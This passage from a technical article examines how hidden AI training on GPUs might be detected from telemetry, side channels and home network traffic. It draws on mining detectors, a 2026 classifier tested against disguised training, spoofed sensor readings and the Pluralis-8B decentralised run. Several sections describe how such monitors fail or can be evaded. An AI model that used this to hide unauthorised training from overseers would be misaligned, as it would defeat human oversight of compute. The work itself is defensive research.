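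Tanana included no AI training among the innocent programs, so this prototype might catch some hidden training by accident. Suppose a run fills the VRAM and holds the GPU at 98% load but stops for 24 seconds every hour to save a 1-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation of the GPU load is about 8 points over the whole hour, which looks innocent, but it could be close to zero over a few minutes between saves, which looks like mining. The run's use of main memory might still fall outside the miners' range. Tanana leaves open whether the method could find a miner while an AI training job was using the same card.

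### Looking for anything unapproved

The classifier from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, was designed to detect a broader range of misuse. Research clusters run a fairly limited set of scientific programs, and an approved user can misuse a cluster without breaking in. In *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent neural network, which suits sequences of readings, to tell authorised from illicit work. They reported over 95% accuracy on four generations of GPU machines.

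*Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier on 83 authorised programs and 17 unauthorised ones, such as miners and password crackers. The system recorded power and memory use, when each GPU operation started, how long it lasted and how much data moved on or off the card. The timing and transfer records could help detect training, which repeats a long sequence of operations at every step. Accuracy was above 95%, but if every program supplied the same number of runs, a classifier that always answered "authorised" would already be right 83% of the time.

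According to PNNL's *Safeguarding the Nation's Supercomputers* (2020), the system learns patterns from legitimate scientific programs and flags unusual activity for a person to check. Hidden training might well look unusual on a cluster that runs only weather simulations, but Zou and colleagues mention no AI training among their illicit programs. Rodinia, one of their collections of authorised programs, includes a small neural-network trainer, so the authorised programs may even have included training.

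*CryingJackpot*, by Gomes, Dias and Correia, groups computers by their network traffic and performance counters, then flags unusual groups for attention. It needs no examples or prior knowledge of the attack. It was designed to find mining, but the principle doesn't depend on it. One office PC that trains a model all night should differ from 50 that are asleep. The comparison would be much less helpful if an intruder used all 51 in the same way.

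### Which signs carry over to training

The table sorts the signs these detectors use by how each would probably respond to hidden training. Several entries are inferences from the detectors' designs, since most of the researchers never tested unauthorised training.

| Sign | Specific to mining? | Hidden training | Games and rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mining program | Yes | Missed | Few false alarms |
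| Connection to a mining pool | Yes | Missed | Few false alarms |
| Regular magnetic peaks | Yes, in tests so far | Missed | Few false alarms in tests |
| Processor counts typical of a hash function | Yes | Missed | Few false alarms on familiar programs |
| Steady load with full VRAM | Partly | Sometimes caught | Some benchmarks flagged, most games pass |
| High power, heat, fan speed and GPU use | No | Caught at full speed | Many false alarms |
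| Heavy load on an unattended machine | No | Caught | Overnight rendering flagged |
| Departure from approved or usual work | No | Caught if training is unusual there | New programs flagged |

The most precise signs of mining are the least useful for detecting training, which needs neither a mining program nor a pool. Network detectors that recognise mining by its traffic pattern, such as the one Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *MineShark*, have a similar limitation. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that several earlier network detectors work only for the pool protocol they were trained on. If a small change in how miners communicate with a pool can disrupt these detectors, they have little chance of recognising training traffic.

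Newer work on cloud machines still concentrates on miners. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a mining detector for Linux cloud servers because earlier tools used too much computing power and missed disguised miners. Both problems would also affect a detector for hidden training, but addressing them doesn't enable a mining detector to detect training. That requires examples of training labeled as the target, which Rahman and Tajdari (2026) supplied for a classifier that separates training from mining and rendering.

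Until such a classifier runs on home computers, unexpected load is probably the most useful sign for their owners. *STRIKE* (2026), a survey of types of cybercrime, lists unusual processor or GPU activity on an idle machine as a common indicator of cryptojacking. The same sign works for hidden training. A Blender rendering job left running overnight would cause a false alarm, but the owner can check whether Blender is still producing frames.

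## The 2026 experiments on recognising training from GPU readings

Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier from 1,404 recordings of GPUs doing known jobs, about 117 hours of GPU time, on nine NVIDIA models. Six were data-centre cards, from the A100 to the newer H200 and B200. The other three were consumer cards: the RTX 4050 Laptop, RTX 5080 and RTX 5090. These are the most useful part of the study for someone worried about a gaming PC, but Rahman and Tajdari included them only to see how well the method carried over to different hardware. Proposals for regulating AI generally leave consumer cards out.

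| Kind of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Training disguised as something else | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptomining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. The nine NVML readings covered power, temperature, memory in use, data traffic, how busy the GPU and its memory were, and the clock speed of each. Collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the card down. NVIDIA's detailed profiling tool gives far more information, but according to Rahman and Tajdari it can make a program take 13 to 54 times as long, so nobody could leave it running all day.

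### How the classifier decides

The classifier turns each window of readings, usually 30 seconds long, into 166 numbers called features. Of these, 117 are plain statistics, such as the average, spread and highest value of each reading. Another 15 compare power, memory and GPU use with their values 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier, which shows whether the load repeats regularly. The rest include the ratio of power to GPU use, the share of time the card sits idle, and how fast memory fills up at the start of a run.

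A random forest of 400 decision trees then makes the decision in two stages. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest combines the trees' answers into a probability.

The first stage separates AI work from everything else, including mining and rendering. It uses all the features, including absolute amounts, because AI jobs tend to use a lot of memory and power.

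The second stage separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari removed the features that give absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed from this stage, which leaves mostly ratios and patterns over time. Absolute levels are easier to imitate than patterns over time, and they also depend on the hardware. A power draw of 150 W is high for a laptop but low for a B200, so a classifier that relied on such numbers would mainly learn to identify the card.

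The combinations of features matter a great deal. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 89.8% with logistic regression, a simpler method that just adds up weighted features.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cards

Besides the main result of 98.2%, the classifier had a recall of 98.9%, meaning that it flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training, and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The test was reasonably strict because all windows from a given run went into either the classifier's training data or the test data.

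These figures cover almost every run, including disguised ones. For undisguised work alone, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on new runs. The two results are hard to reconcile, because false positives come from innocent jobs, which nobody had disguised. Training the classifier on disguised runs may have made it flag more innocent jobs.

The method works on new hardware if the classifier is trained on a wide enough range of GPUs. When one GPU model was left out of the training data, the classifier was still at least 99.4% accurate on that model. A classifier trained on only one data-centre card was over 90% accurate on other data-centre cards, but one trained on only one consumer card often did worse than chance, scoring below 50%, on data-centre hardware.

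Rahman and Tajdari consider that last result irrelevant to regulators, who could collect readings from many kinds of card. It matters more for a home-built detector. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same consumer card, it reached 95.1% on the laptop and 99.9% on the RTX 5080, so an owner could build a decent detector for their own PC that turns out to be useless on a rented server. The study's innocent workloads include Blender and video encoding, but it mentions no games, so its false-positive rate on a PC that mostly runs games is unknown.

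### Why the backward pass leaves an energy trace

Every calculation on a chip uses energy because it switches transistors. Training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, and therefore about three times as much energy, no matter how the software spreads the work over time.

A training step takes about three times as much energy as a forward pass on the same batch, but it doesn't show up as triple the power. Suppose the forward pass takes 50 joules and the full training step takes 150. A card already at its 300 W limit takes a sixth of a second for the forward pass and half a second for the training step, and the power reading is 300 W both times. Someone who sees the card run at 300 W for an hour knows how much energy it used but not how many tokens it processed, so they can't tell training from inference on three times as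 many tokens.

In practice, inference often draws less power than training, because inference servers spend time waiting for requests and fetching data from memory. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres that show this difference. They expect energy-based features to become more important as people learn to evade detection based on other features.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

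The simplest detector would raise an alarm whenever a reading crossed a fixed threshold. Rahman and Tajdari tested a version of this idea using arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Training has a characteristic range of arithmetic intensity, but 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they tried on an H100 (35.3%) also fell inside it.

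The closest match to training was a language model reading a prompt. It processes all the prompt's tokens together, which is nearly the same work as the forward pass in training. When the model writes its answer one token at a time, it fetches a lot of data for very little arithmetic, so its intensity drops well below training's. The 35% figure shows that no threshold would separate the two groups, but it does not estimate how often a threshold would go wrong in an ordinary data centre, because the sweep deliberately looked for difficult cases.

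Power readings have the same problem. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) grouped GPU programs by how often and how far they exceeded half of the card's rated power. One group contained image generation, language-model inference, and simulations of molecules and fluids. Training of the language model LLaMA 2 fell into the same group as some of that model's inference runs but not others, depending on how many requests the card handled at once during inference. They conclude that average, median or peak power alone can't describe a whole program. They were trying to save electricity, not detect training, so they had no reason to make different kinds of program look alike.

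### What a heavy job does to power and temperature

The traces that Benda and colleagues published in November 2026 also show that a heavy job appears in power readings sooner than in temperature readings. Their L40S card idled at 45 W and 30 °C. When their stand-in for training started, power jumped to 349 W immediately, but temperature took about two minutes to settle at 66 °C. A detector that monitors power can therefore react within seconds.

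The L40S has a power limit of 350 W, and the card cut its clock speed from about 2,520 MHz to about 1,480 MHz as it warmed up, presumably to stay within that limit. The 349 W reading therefore reflects the card's limit more than the training, and any other job that reached that limit would give the same reading.

Temperature is no better at identifying the job. The L40S warmed by 36 °C for an extra 304 W, or about 0.12 °C per watt, compared with roughly 0.45 for the RTX 4060 gaming card in Puspa and Chowdhury's test. The relationship varied even on the L40S. Another workload, which used the card's memory heavily, reached 65 °C while drawing only 237 W, perhaps because the airflow or the individual card was different.

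The stand-in miner ran no mining software, so its 87 W and 35 °C are weak evidence about real mining. The memory-hammering workload may be a better guide, because Ethash-style mining also spends most of its time on memory lookups. A real miner on this card would probably draw closer to that workload's 237 W than to 87 W.

### How far to trust honest readings

A GPU's readings can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked the power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, some of them against an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation listed the accuracy as within 5 W, but the error was about 5%, or 15 W on a card drawing 300 W.

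The power sensors in the A100 and H100 measured only a quarter of the time. If a program was busy while the sensor wasn't measuring, the reading was far too low, and the same program on an A100 could appear to draw anywhere from 80 W to 200 W. NVIDIA may have improved this in later products.

The readings are also infrequent. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's built-in sensor produces a new value only about ten times a second, and Rahman and Tajdari read it once a second. That is too slow to follow training steps of a quarter of a second, though it can still catch longer pauses. 98.2% is impressive with such infrequent readings, and the A100 and H100 were among the cards the classifier did best on.

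Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug check of the RTX 5080 desktop covered 49 workloads and 13,571 seconds. The whole PC drew 48 W when idle, of which the card reported 22 W. For the 13 workloads that involved no disguise, the best fit was:

wall power = 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 W

For each extra watt the card reported, the power drawn at the wall rose by about one watt. The 76 W is what the rest of the PC uses while the card is working. The formula's typical error was 38 W, so it is accurate on average but less so from one second to the next, largely because the main processor's load also varies.

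### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. In each round they invented new ways to make training look like other work, then retrained the classifier on the results. They ended up with 20 families of disguises.

A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs detected 0% to 100% of the disguised runs, depending on the disguise. After training on examples of a particular disguise, it detected every run that used it. Disguises absent from the training data are a fairer test, because a defender wouldn't have examples of a real intruder's disguise in advance. The classifier detected 59–100% of these runs in the first round and 98–100% by the fourth. In the fifth round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and detection of unseen disguises fell to 43–87%. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to stealing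 the regulator's software. But they published the classifier, so anyone can now study that version.

Detection averaged 92.2% across all the unseen disguises. It was at least 99.6% for training spread over several GPUs in one server, because the cards exchange a lot of data and the evader has to disguise that as well. This result is more useful for data centres than for gaming PCs, which nearly always have one card. All the disguises used a standard training framework, so the results don't cover evasion with custom GPU code.

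### One GPU in 10,000

A false-positive rate of 3.06% is about three times the 1% in the earlier example of a provider with one case of hidden training among 10,000 GPUs. If the provider checks each GPU once at this higher rate, the 9,999 GPUs without hidden training produce about 306 false alarms (9,999 × 3.06%). The GPU with hidden training very probably produces one true alarm. An alarm picked at random therefore has about a 0.3% chance of being true.

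In the study, 97.4% of alarms were correct with the same classifier and error rates, because 62% of the runs were training.

Checking each card three times would nearly eliminate false alarms if errors were independent. An innocent card would then fail all three checks with a probability of 0.0306³, or about 0.003%, which would leave an average of 0.3 false alarms among the 9,999 innocent cards. The provider would still catch the hidden run 97% of the time, and the three checks would take a minute and a half.

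But the errors aren't independent. If an inference job looks like training in one 30-second window because of how it works, it will probably look like training in the next window too. The study's figures support this. If the errors were independent, a majority vote of four 30-second checks, each wrong 1.8% of the time, should be about 99.8% accurate, even with every tie counted as a mistake. A 120-second window contains as much data as those four checks, yet accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for every window from 15 to 120 seconds.

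The provider could instead require a higher probability before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. Other kinds of evidence, such as the customer's stated purpose, the network traffic or the account's history, would help more, because an inference job whose GPU readings resemble training may not look suspicious in any of them.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when there were already grounds for suspicion. If an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the noise from their PC at night is caused by hidden training, and the classifier has the same error rates on that PC, an alarm raises the chance to about 78%.

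### When the machine reports false readings

The main objection to this approach is that an intruder with full control of a machine can make NVML return any numbers, or replay readings recorded from an innocent job. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes mining malware, found by Elastic Security Labs, that reported GPU use as 0% and faked the temperature and power figures. No classifier can correct for this, because the real readings never reach it.

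Rahman and Tajdari list what tamper-resistant hardware would have to provide: a way to read the sensors that software can't alter, a signature on each reading that prevents forgery and replay, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Current GPUs don't offer this. Tampering is less of a problem for a cloud provider, because an intruder in a customer's account normally controls only the rented software, not the machine underneath.

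In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to detect GPU use without these readings. A second, trusted computer sends the GPU a puzzle, then checks the answer and how long it took. If another job is using the card, the answer arrives late, whatever NVML reports. They built three timed puzzles, each of which loads a different part of the chip: a hash search similar to mining, a long chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order, and a set of large matrix multiplications. The matrix puzzle competes for the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI work. Larger language models delayed it more.

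The fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The trusted computer fills most of the card's VRAM with random data, 60 GB on an H100 in the experiment. At an unpredictable moment, it requests a calculation that reads from scattered places in that data. If another program has pushed the data out into the host machine's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower connection. This added more than 350 milliseconds, and the two cases remained easy to tell apart when the test ran over a network.

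These tests detect that a card is busy or full, but not what it is doing. Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside language models doing inference, never alongside training, and they give no false-positive rates. The memory test could also miss some training. An H100 usually has 80 GB, so 60 GB of random data leaves 20 GB free. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model of up to 1.25 billion parameters, not counting activations. A tester would have to fill nearly the whole card to rule this out. That would disrupt almost nothing on a card that is supposed to be idle, but a cloud provider could hardly do it to customers who are paying for the memory.

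The more direct reply to the objection is to measure from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, much as MagTracer uses a magnetic sensor to find mining. The probe took 10 million measurements a second for five seconds at a time. A two-stage random forest learned from 930 such recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models absent from its training data. An intruder who arrives over the internet could alter the probe's measurements only by changing how the training itself runs.

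At this speed the parts of a training step become visible. The optimiser's update stands out most because the card is mainly moving data and its current becomes quieter, which doesn't happen during inference. The equipment could probably be much cheaper, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one measurement in 256. They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. When trained on other disguises, the detector caught 48–100% of it, and 98–100% with an added rule for detecting the optimiser's quiet period.

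All of these results come from a single GPU. The 25 non-AI workloads were mostly basic operations such as sorting and multiplying matrices, and included no mining, rendering or games, so the false-positive rate on a home PC is unknown here too. Fitting the probe also requires physical access, which is easy for a data-centre owner but hard for anyone else to arrange.

Most people will take the outside measurement with a smart plug, which can expose a false power reading but can't distinguish training from mining. If the card in Rahman and Tajdari's desktop reported 150 W while drawing 300 W, their formula would predict 222 W at the wall, but the plug would show about 367 W. This 145 W gap is nearly four times the formula's typical error. A busy CPU could also cause a gap that large, as happened in some of their disguised runs, where the rest of the PC used 180–230 W. When the PC should be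 idle, such as while its owner is asleep, the plug should read about 48 W, so a reading of 367 W needs explaining whichever part is responsible.

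## Pluralis-8B: the network traffic of training on home connections

A single PC can train a small model almost entirely offline. To train a larger one, a thief has to use many machines, which must exchange data during training. The router and the internet provider can measure that traffic even if a computer's own GPU readings are false.

The best public record of network traffic from training on home connections comes from a run that everyone joined willingly. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, the company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, partly on GPUs that outside contributors connected over the internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and the software behind it, also called Agora.

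### Who supplied the GPUs

The run processed about 500 billion tokens in 40 days and settled at about 170,000 tokens per second. Contributors connected 330 machines in all, with about 60 online at a time. The run processed 63% as many tokens as a group of H100s in one place with the same total rated speed would have.

Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model on its own data-centre machines and kept four of its machines on each part in between. If it used the same kind of graphics card throughout, contributors supplied about 44% of the run's computing power and Pluralis supplied the rest.

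The contributed machines weren't typical home PCs either. The median one had 504 GB of main memory and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s, and 22% used the L40S, a data-centre card. Avraham and colleagues describe them as mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections. That is accurate about the chips, but a machine with 504 GB of memory is much more likely to be a rented server than a gaming PC, and Pluralis' *Requirements* lists cloud companies that rent out suitable machines. The run is good evidence of what this kind of training sends over a network, but much weaker evidence that ordinary home PCs could do it.

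### Why the plain method fails at home

The plain method is to synchronise full copies of the model after every step. With 1 billion parameters and many machines, each machine has to send about 4 GB per step, twice the size of its 2-byte gradients:

4 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 40 Mbit/s = 800 seconds

Forty megabits per second is a realistic upload speed for a home. OpenVault (2026), which analyses usage data from broadband companies, gives an average of 47.3 Mbit/s for the second quarter of 2026. At 47.3 Mbit/s, the exchange would take 676 seconds.

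If the graphics card needed 10 seconds to compute each step, it would sit idle 99% of the time and complete about 107 steps a day. At that rate, Pluralis-8B's 60,000 steps would take a year and a half. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, which would take about 5,000 years to train over 60 Mbit/s connections.

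Training this way on a hijacked PC would also fill the household's upload capacity day and night. The family would probably notice their video calls breaking up long before the training produced a useful model.

### Exchanging less

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is one of the methods that synchronise up to 500 times less often. Each machine trains alone for many steps. The machines then average their changes since the last exchange, and all continue from the same updated parameters. DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss in quality.

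The software can also shrink each exchange by rounding the values it sends from 16 bits to 4, or by sending only a quarter of them and holding back the rest for later. The table applies these savings to the same model, again assuming 10 seconds per step and a 40 Mbit/s upload speed.

| Method | Sent per exchange | Time to send | Steps per day | Upload per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 4 GB | 800 s | 107 | 427 GB |
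| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | 4 GB | 800 s | 7,400 | 60 GB |
| DiLoCo with 4-bit values | 1 GB | 200 s | 8,300 | 17 GB |
| DiLoCo with a quarter of the 4-bit values | 0.25 GB | 50 s | 8,600 | 4.3 GB |

The last row leaves out the extra data that identifies which values the machine is sending. The upload shrinks a hundredfold, and the card spends only about 1% of its time waiting.

These savings reduce the quality of the model somewhat. Epoch AI calculates from published DiLoCo results that going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a central cluster. Many of the compression methods also have not been tested at large scale or in combination.

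Large runs have used some of them. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, sent 8-bit values, and each exchange still took 7 minutes. Sending nearly 20 GB in 7 minutes requires about 380 Mbit/s, an upload speed few homes have. At 40 Mbit/s, the same exchange would take over an hour.

On a network, plain DiLoCo would appear as large bursts separated by long quiet periods. Newer versions smooth out that pattern, though they are designed to save time, not to avoid detection. In plain DiLoCo, each exchange stops all computation until the slowest connection has finished, and one broken connection can abort it (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026). *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the method they propose, runs some or all of the averaging in the background during the next round of training. On models of up to about a billion parameters, this kept the GPUs much busier, and training progressed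 roughly as well as with DiLoCo. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, synchronises different parts of the model at different times. Combined with 4-bit values, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of plain DiLoCo, according to Epoch AI. With either method, an internet provider would see a lower and steadier upload, and GPU readings would show fewer pauses.

All these versions of DiLoCo keep a full copy of the model on every machine, and most gaming cards don't have enough VRAM to train even 1 billion parameters in full. Traffic this light is therefore realistic only for small models or for LoRA, which sends gradients only for the parameters it adds. In the earlier example, LoRA added 35 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model, and their gradients take up 70 MB. Exchanging them every 500 steps would add only about 2.4 GB a day to a household's uploads. Monitoring traffic volume is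 least likely to catch a thief who adapts an existing model.

### Splitting the model into stages

Pluralis-8B was too large to fit in full on each contributor's graphics card, so Pluralis divided its 32 layers into seven consecutive stages. The first and last stages had six layers each and ran only on Pluralis' machines. The five middle stages had four layers each, or about 0.9 billion parameters per stage. For each middle stage, about 15 machines, most of them contributors', held copies and shared the work.

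Programs called trainers carried data from stage to stage. They needed no GPU, and about 745 of them were active at once. For a piece of text 4,096 tokens long, the process went like this:

1. A trainer sent the text to a machine in the first stage, which returned activations.
2. The trainer passed these to a machine in the second stage, and so on up to the last stage, which calculated the error.
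3. The trainer then went back through the same machines in reverse order. It sent each one its original input again, along with the gradient from the stage after it.
4. Each machine repeated its forward pass, ran the backward pass and kept the gradients for its own parameters. It returned only the gradient that the stage before it needed.

The layers of this model use 5,120 numbers to represent each token, so without compression every one of these messages would have been very large:

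4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits = 671 Mbit

Sending the full activations at 200 Mbit/s takes over three seconds, while a middle stage typically took about 0.3 seconds to compute a pass. Pluralis therefore built the model so that each layer could change the activations in only about 51 independent directions. The machines had to send only 51 numbers per token, from which the receiver could rebuild all 5,120 exactly. This reduced each message to about 6.7 Mbit (0.84 MB).

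A contributor's machine received three of these messages and sent back two for every piece of text. Contributors averaged about 80 pieces a minute, which works out to 18 Mbit/s of upload and 27 Mbit/s of download. A machine working at full speed may have sent more. If the 15 machines in a stage had shared the run's 170,000 tokens per second equally, each would have handled about twice that many pieces.

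The copies of each stage also had to be kept in sync. Each machine updated its own copy and never sent out the gradients for its parameters. Every 20 steps, or about 17 minutes, 5% of the parameters were averaged across the copies, a different 5% each time. Each time, a contributor sent about 1,450 Mbit (181 MB) to four of Pluralis' machines and received a similar amount back. Spread over 17 minutes, that adds only 1.5 Mbit/s in each direction.

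In total, an average contributor's machine would have uploaded about 209 GB and downloaded about 305 GB a day, estimated from the message sizes and the average pace of work. When Avraham and colleagues planned the run, they calculated a worst case of 113 to 186 Mbit/s, but this assumed more than twice as much text per minute and an averaging round completed in ten seconds.

### How that compares with a household

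OpenVault's *Download:Upload ratio falls 32.5% since 2019* (2026) reports that cable subscribers upload an average of 58.2 GB each per month, up 19.2% in a year. Computer Weekly reports 94.1 GB for fibre subscribers. An average Pluralis-8B contributor would have uploaded the cable subscriber's monthly average in less than seven hours.

| Activity | Upload over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Mining Ethereum Classic | about 0.1 GB |
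| Average cable household | 58 GB |
| Average fibre household | 94 GB |
| 1-billion-parameter model, DiLoCo with a quarter of the 4-bit values | about 130 GB |
| 1-billion-parameter model, DiLoCo alone | about 1,800 GB |
| Average Pluralis-8B contributor | about 6,300 GB |

The mining figure counts both directions and assumes 17 packets a minute, the rate that Shi and colleagues recorded, at 150 bytes each.

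Uploads would also have made up an unusually large share of a Pluralis-8B contributor's traffic, at about 41%, compared with about 8% for an average cable household.

Uploads on this scale would be unusual even on a fast connection. OpenVault's *Upstream usage surges 21.7%; total usage reaches 767.4 GB* (2026) compares two groups of customers in the same broadband system. On average, the fibre customers could upload at 677 Mbit/s and the cable customers at 17.3 Mbit/s, but the fibre customers uploaded only 66% more. The cable customers uploaded 56 GB a month, about 1% of what their connections could have carried. Their average connection would also have been slightly too slow for an average Pluralis-8B contributor, which needed about 19 Mbit/s.

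Some innocent uploads are just as large for a while. According to POTs and PANs' *Broadband Usage 1Q 2026* (2026), OpenVault attributes most of the growth in uploads to computers syncing with the cloud. Backing up 1 TB of photos and videos for the first time takes about two days at 47.3 Mbit/s, and in those two days the household uploads more than a Pluralis-8B contributor would. After that, backups send only what has changed.

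Video is harder to rule out because it can run continuously. Four security cameras that each stream 2 Mbit/s to the cloud would upload 2,600 GB a month, more than the DiLoCo example without compression. However, they would download almost nothing and would normally send everything to one company. Eight hours of video calls a day at 3 Mbit/s would produce much less traffic, about 11 GB a day. Peer-to-peer file sharing is probably the closest match to training, since it can send and receive large amounts for days and connects to many unrelated addresses.

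A provider that set a limit on total traffic would therefore get a lot of false alarms. A Pluralis-8B contributor would pass 2 TB in about four days, but 5.9% of the subscribers in OpenVault's data use at least that much in a month, so a monthly limit of 2 TB would flag about 590 of every 10,000 homes.

Some kinds of training also upload very little. In reinforcement learning, many machines may only generate answers, which a smaller group uses to update the model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model for which more than 800 machines generated text. Each such machine has to download new versions of the model, at about 64 GB each with 16-bit parameters, but sends back only text. Its traffic could look like that of a household that downloads a lot of video games.

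### Finding miners by the rhythm of their messages

Mining sends too little data to be detected by volume, so network detectors look for its traffic pattern, which survives encryption. In a typical example from Xi and colleagues, the pool sends a job in a 302-byte packet, the miner returns a result in 217 bytes, and the pool confirms it in 105 bytes. Small acknowledgements pass in between, and most gaps last between half a second and two seconds. The sizes depend on the currency and software, but within one connection each kind of message keeps its size and the order hardly changes.

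The MineShark detector received a copy of all traffic passing through a university's internet gateway, about 7 Gbit/s on average. For every 50 packets in a connection, it filled in a grid with the packet sizes and delays in each direction. A type of neural network often used for images then searched the grid for the repeated pattern of mining traffic.

MineShark ran automatic checks on each match. It discarded an address if more than 90% of the suspicious connections to it had matched only once, because real mining connections keep matching for hours. It ranked the remaining addresses by how long the connections lasted, how strongly they matched and how few machines on campus used them at the same time. Finally, it could contact an address and ask for mining work, as a real miner would. An answer confirmed that the address belonged to a mining pool.

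Between March and December 2023, MineShark found 105 mining pool addresses, and 17.6% of the mining connections it recorded were encrypted. Commercial security systems on the same network took an average of five days longer than MineShark to catch unencrypted mining and 19 days longer to catch encrypted mining. They missed 13 of the addresses. The comparison favors MineShark because it excludes every pool that a commercial system blocked first. It also doesn't measure how many pools both MineShark and the commercial systems missed.

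A similar detector for training could also raise many false alarms. The neural network flagged on the order of 100,000 harmless connections a day, which the automatic checks reduced to about 100 suspicious addresses. In July 2023, Xi and colleagues installed a new version that had a false-positive rate of 0.1% in offline tests. On live traffic, the share flagged rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, but the number of pools found also tripled.

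One 0.84 MB message from Pluralis-8B fills nearly 600 full-size packets, so MineShark's 50-packet window would fall inside a single message and look like part of any large file transfer. A detector with much longer windows might find that the messages repeat. It still couldn't check for training by asking a server for work, as it can for mining, because a private training run, unlike a public pool, doesn't have to answer strangers. Even in Pluralis' open run, machines refused connections from anyone without a signed credential.

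### Could an ordinary hijacked PC take part?

To join Pluralis-8B, a machine needed at least 24 GB of VRAM, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of 200 Mbit/s. The slowest download speed among the admitted machines was 213 Mbit/s. Latency, the time a message takes to reach the other machines and return, could be at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis' *Quick Start* also requires an open network port and warns that the latency check routinely rejects machines outside North America.

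Most gaming PCs would fail several of these tests. The 6 GB laptop and 16 GB desktop that Rahman and Tajdari used have too little VRAM, and many gaming PCs have only 16 GB of main memory. Agora keeps the optimiser's data in main memory to save space on the card, but this data takes up only about 11 GB for one middle stage, so a leaner program might need much less than 80 GB. Home routers also normally block unrequested incoming connections, so an open port in the router's settings that the owner can't explain is worth investigating.

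The bandwidth limit came from tests with simulated contributors. At 200 Mbit/s, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds were incomplete, while 50 and 100 Mbit/s produced more failures. Bandwidth above the limit did not affect how much work a contributor did. Latency seemed to matter more. Contributors with the shortest delays processed 98 pieces of text a minute, compared with 58 for those with the longest, but the machines with short delays also tended to have better cards for this work.

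After downloading its stage of the model, a new machine needed nearly seven more hours to join the run. It followed the averaging for 400 steps without doing any work, then ran 100 practice steps that didn't count towards the run, at about 50 seconds per step. A hijacked PC used only while its owner slept would spend most of each night rejoining.

Pluralis chose these limits, and another design could have lower ones. Its previous public run, Node0-7.5B in September 2025, used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, some on connections as slow as 80 Mbit/s (Snewin, *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*). The machines exchanged gradients at every step, compressed from about 800 MB to 12.5 MB per layer. But the run processed only 36.6 billion tokens, and Avraham and colleagues say that waiting for these exchanges had become the main bottleneck.

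A botnet of several thousand gaming PCs would therefore contain few machines that could run Agora in its current form. Workstations and GPU servers are much more suitable, and they are more likely to be on a company or university network where somebody monitors the traffic.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption would hide the text, activations and parameters from an internet provider, but not the volume of traffic, which would be the most obvious sign of training. An average Pluralis-8B contributor sent about 19 Mbit/s and received about 28 Mbit/s, and this traffic would not need to fall overnight.

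The timing is more distinctive. A contributor's machine announced itself to the others every 30 seconds, reported statistics every minute and sent a burst of parameters about every 17 minutes. All the machines in a stage started averaging at about the same time, so their bursts coincided. An internet provider serving several of those homes could compare their traffic and find bursts of the same size at the same moments. Separate households would have no reason to synchronize their backups in this way.

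The set of addresses would also look unusual for a home PC. Each contributor exchanged data with many of the 745 trainers (some of which may have shared an address), the four averaging machines and other members of its stage. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* explains that contributors to Pluralis-13B, a test run from September 2026, passed activations directly to one another. A PC in that kind of run would exchange most of its data with other contributors, so the provider might see dozens of homes and rented servers sending each other hundreds of gigabytes. If an intruder sent everything through a relay, the provider would see only one address, but the volume and most of the timing would be the same.

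None of this would prove that the traffic was AI training or that the owner hadn't agreed to it, so the provider would have to ask the customer. The owner can find out much more by comparing each device's uploads, which many home routers show, with the GPU load or the reading on a smart plug. A cloud backup may send 200 GB in a day, but it doesn't require the graphics card to run at full power.

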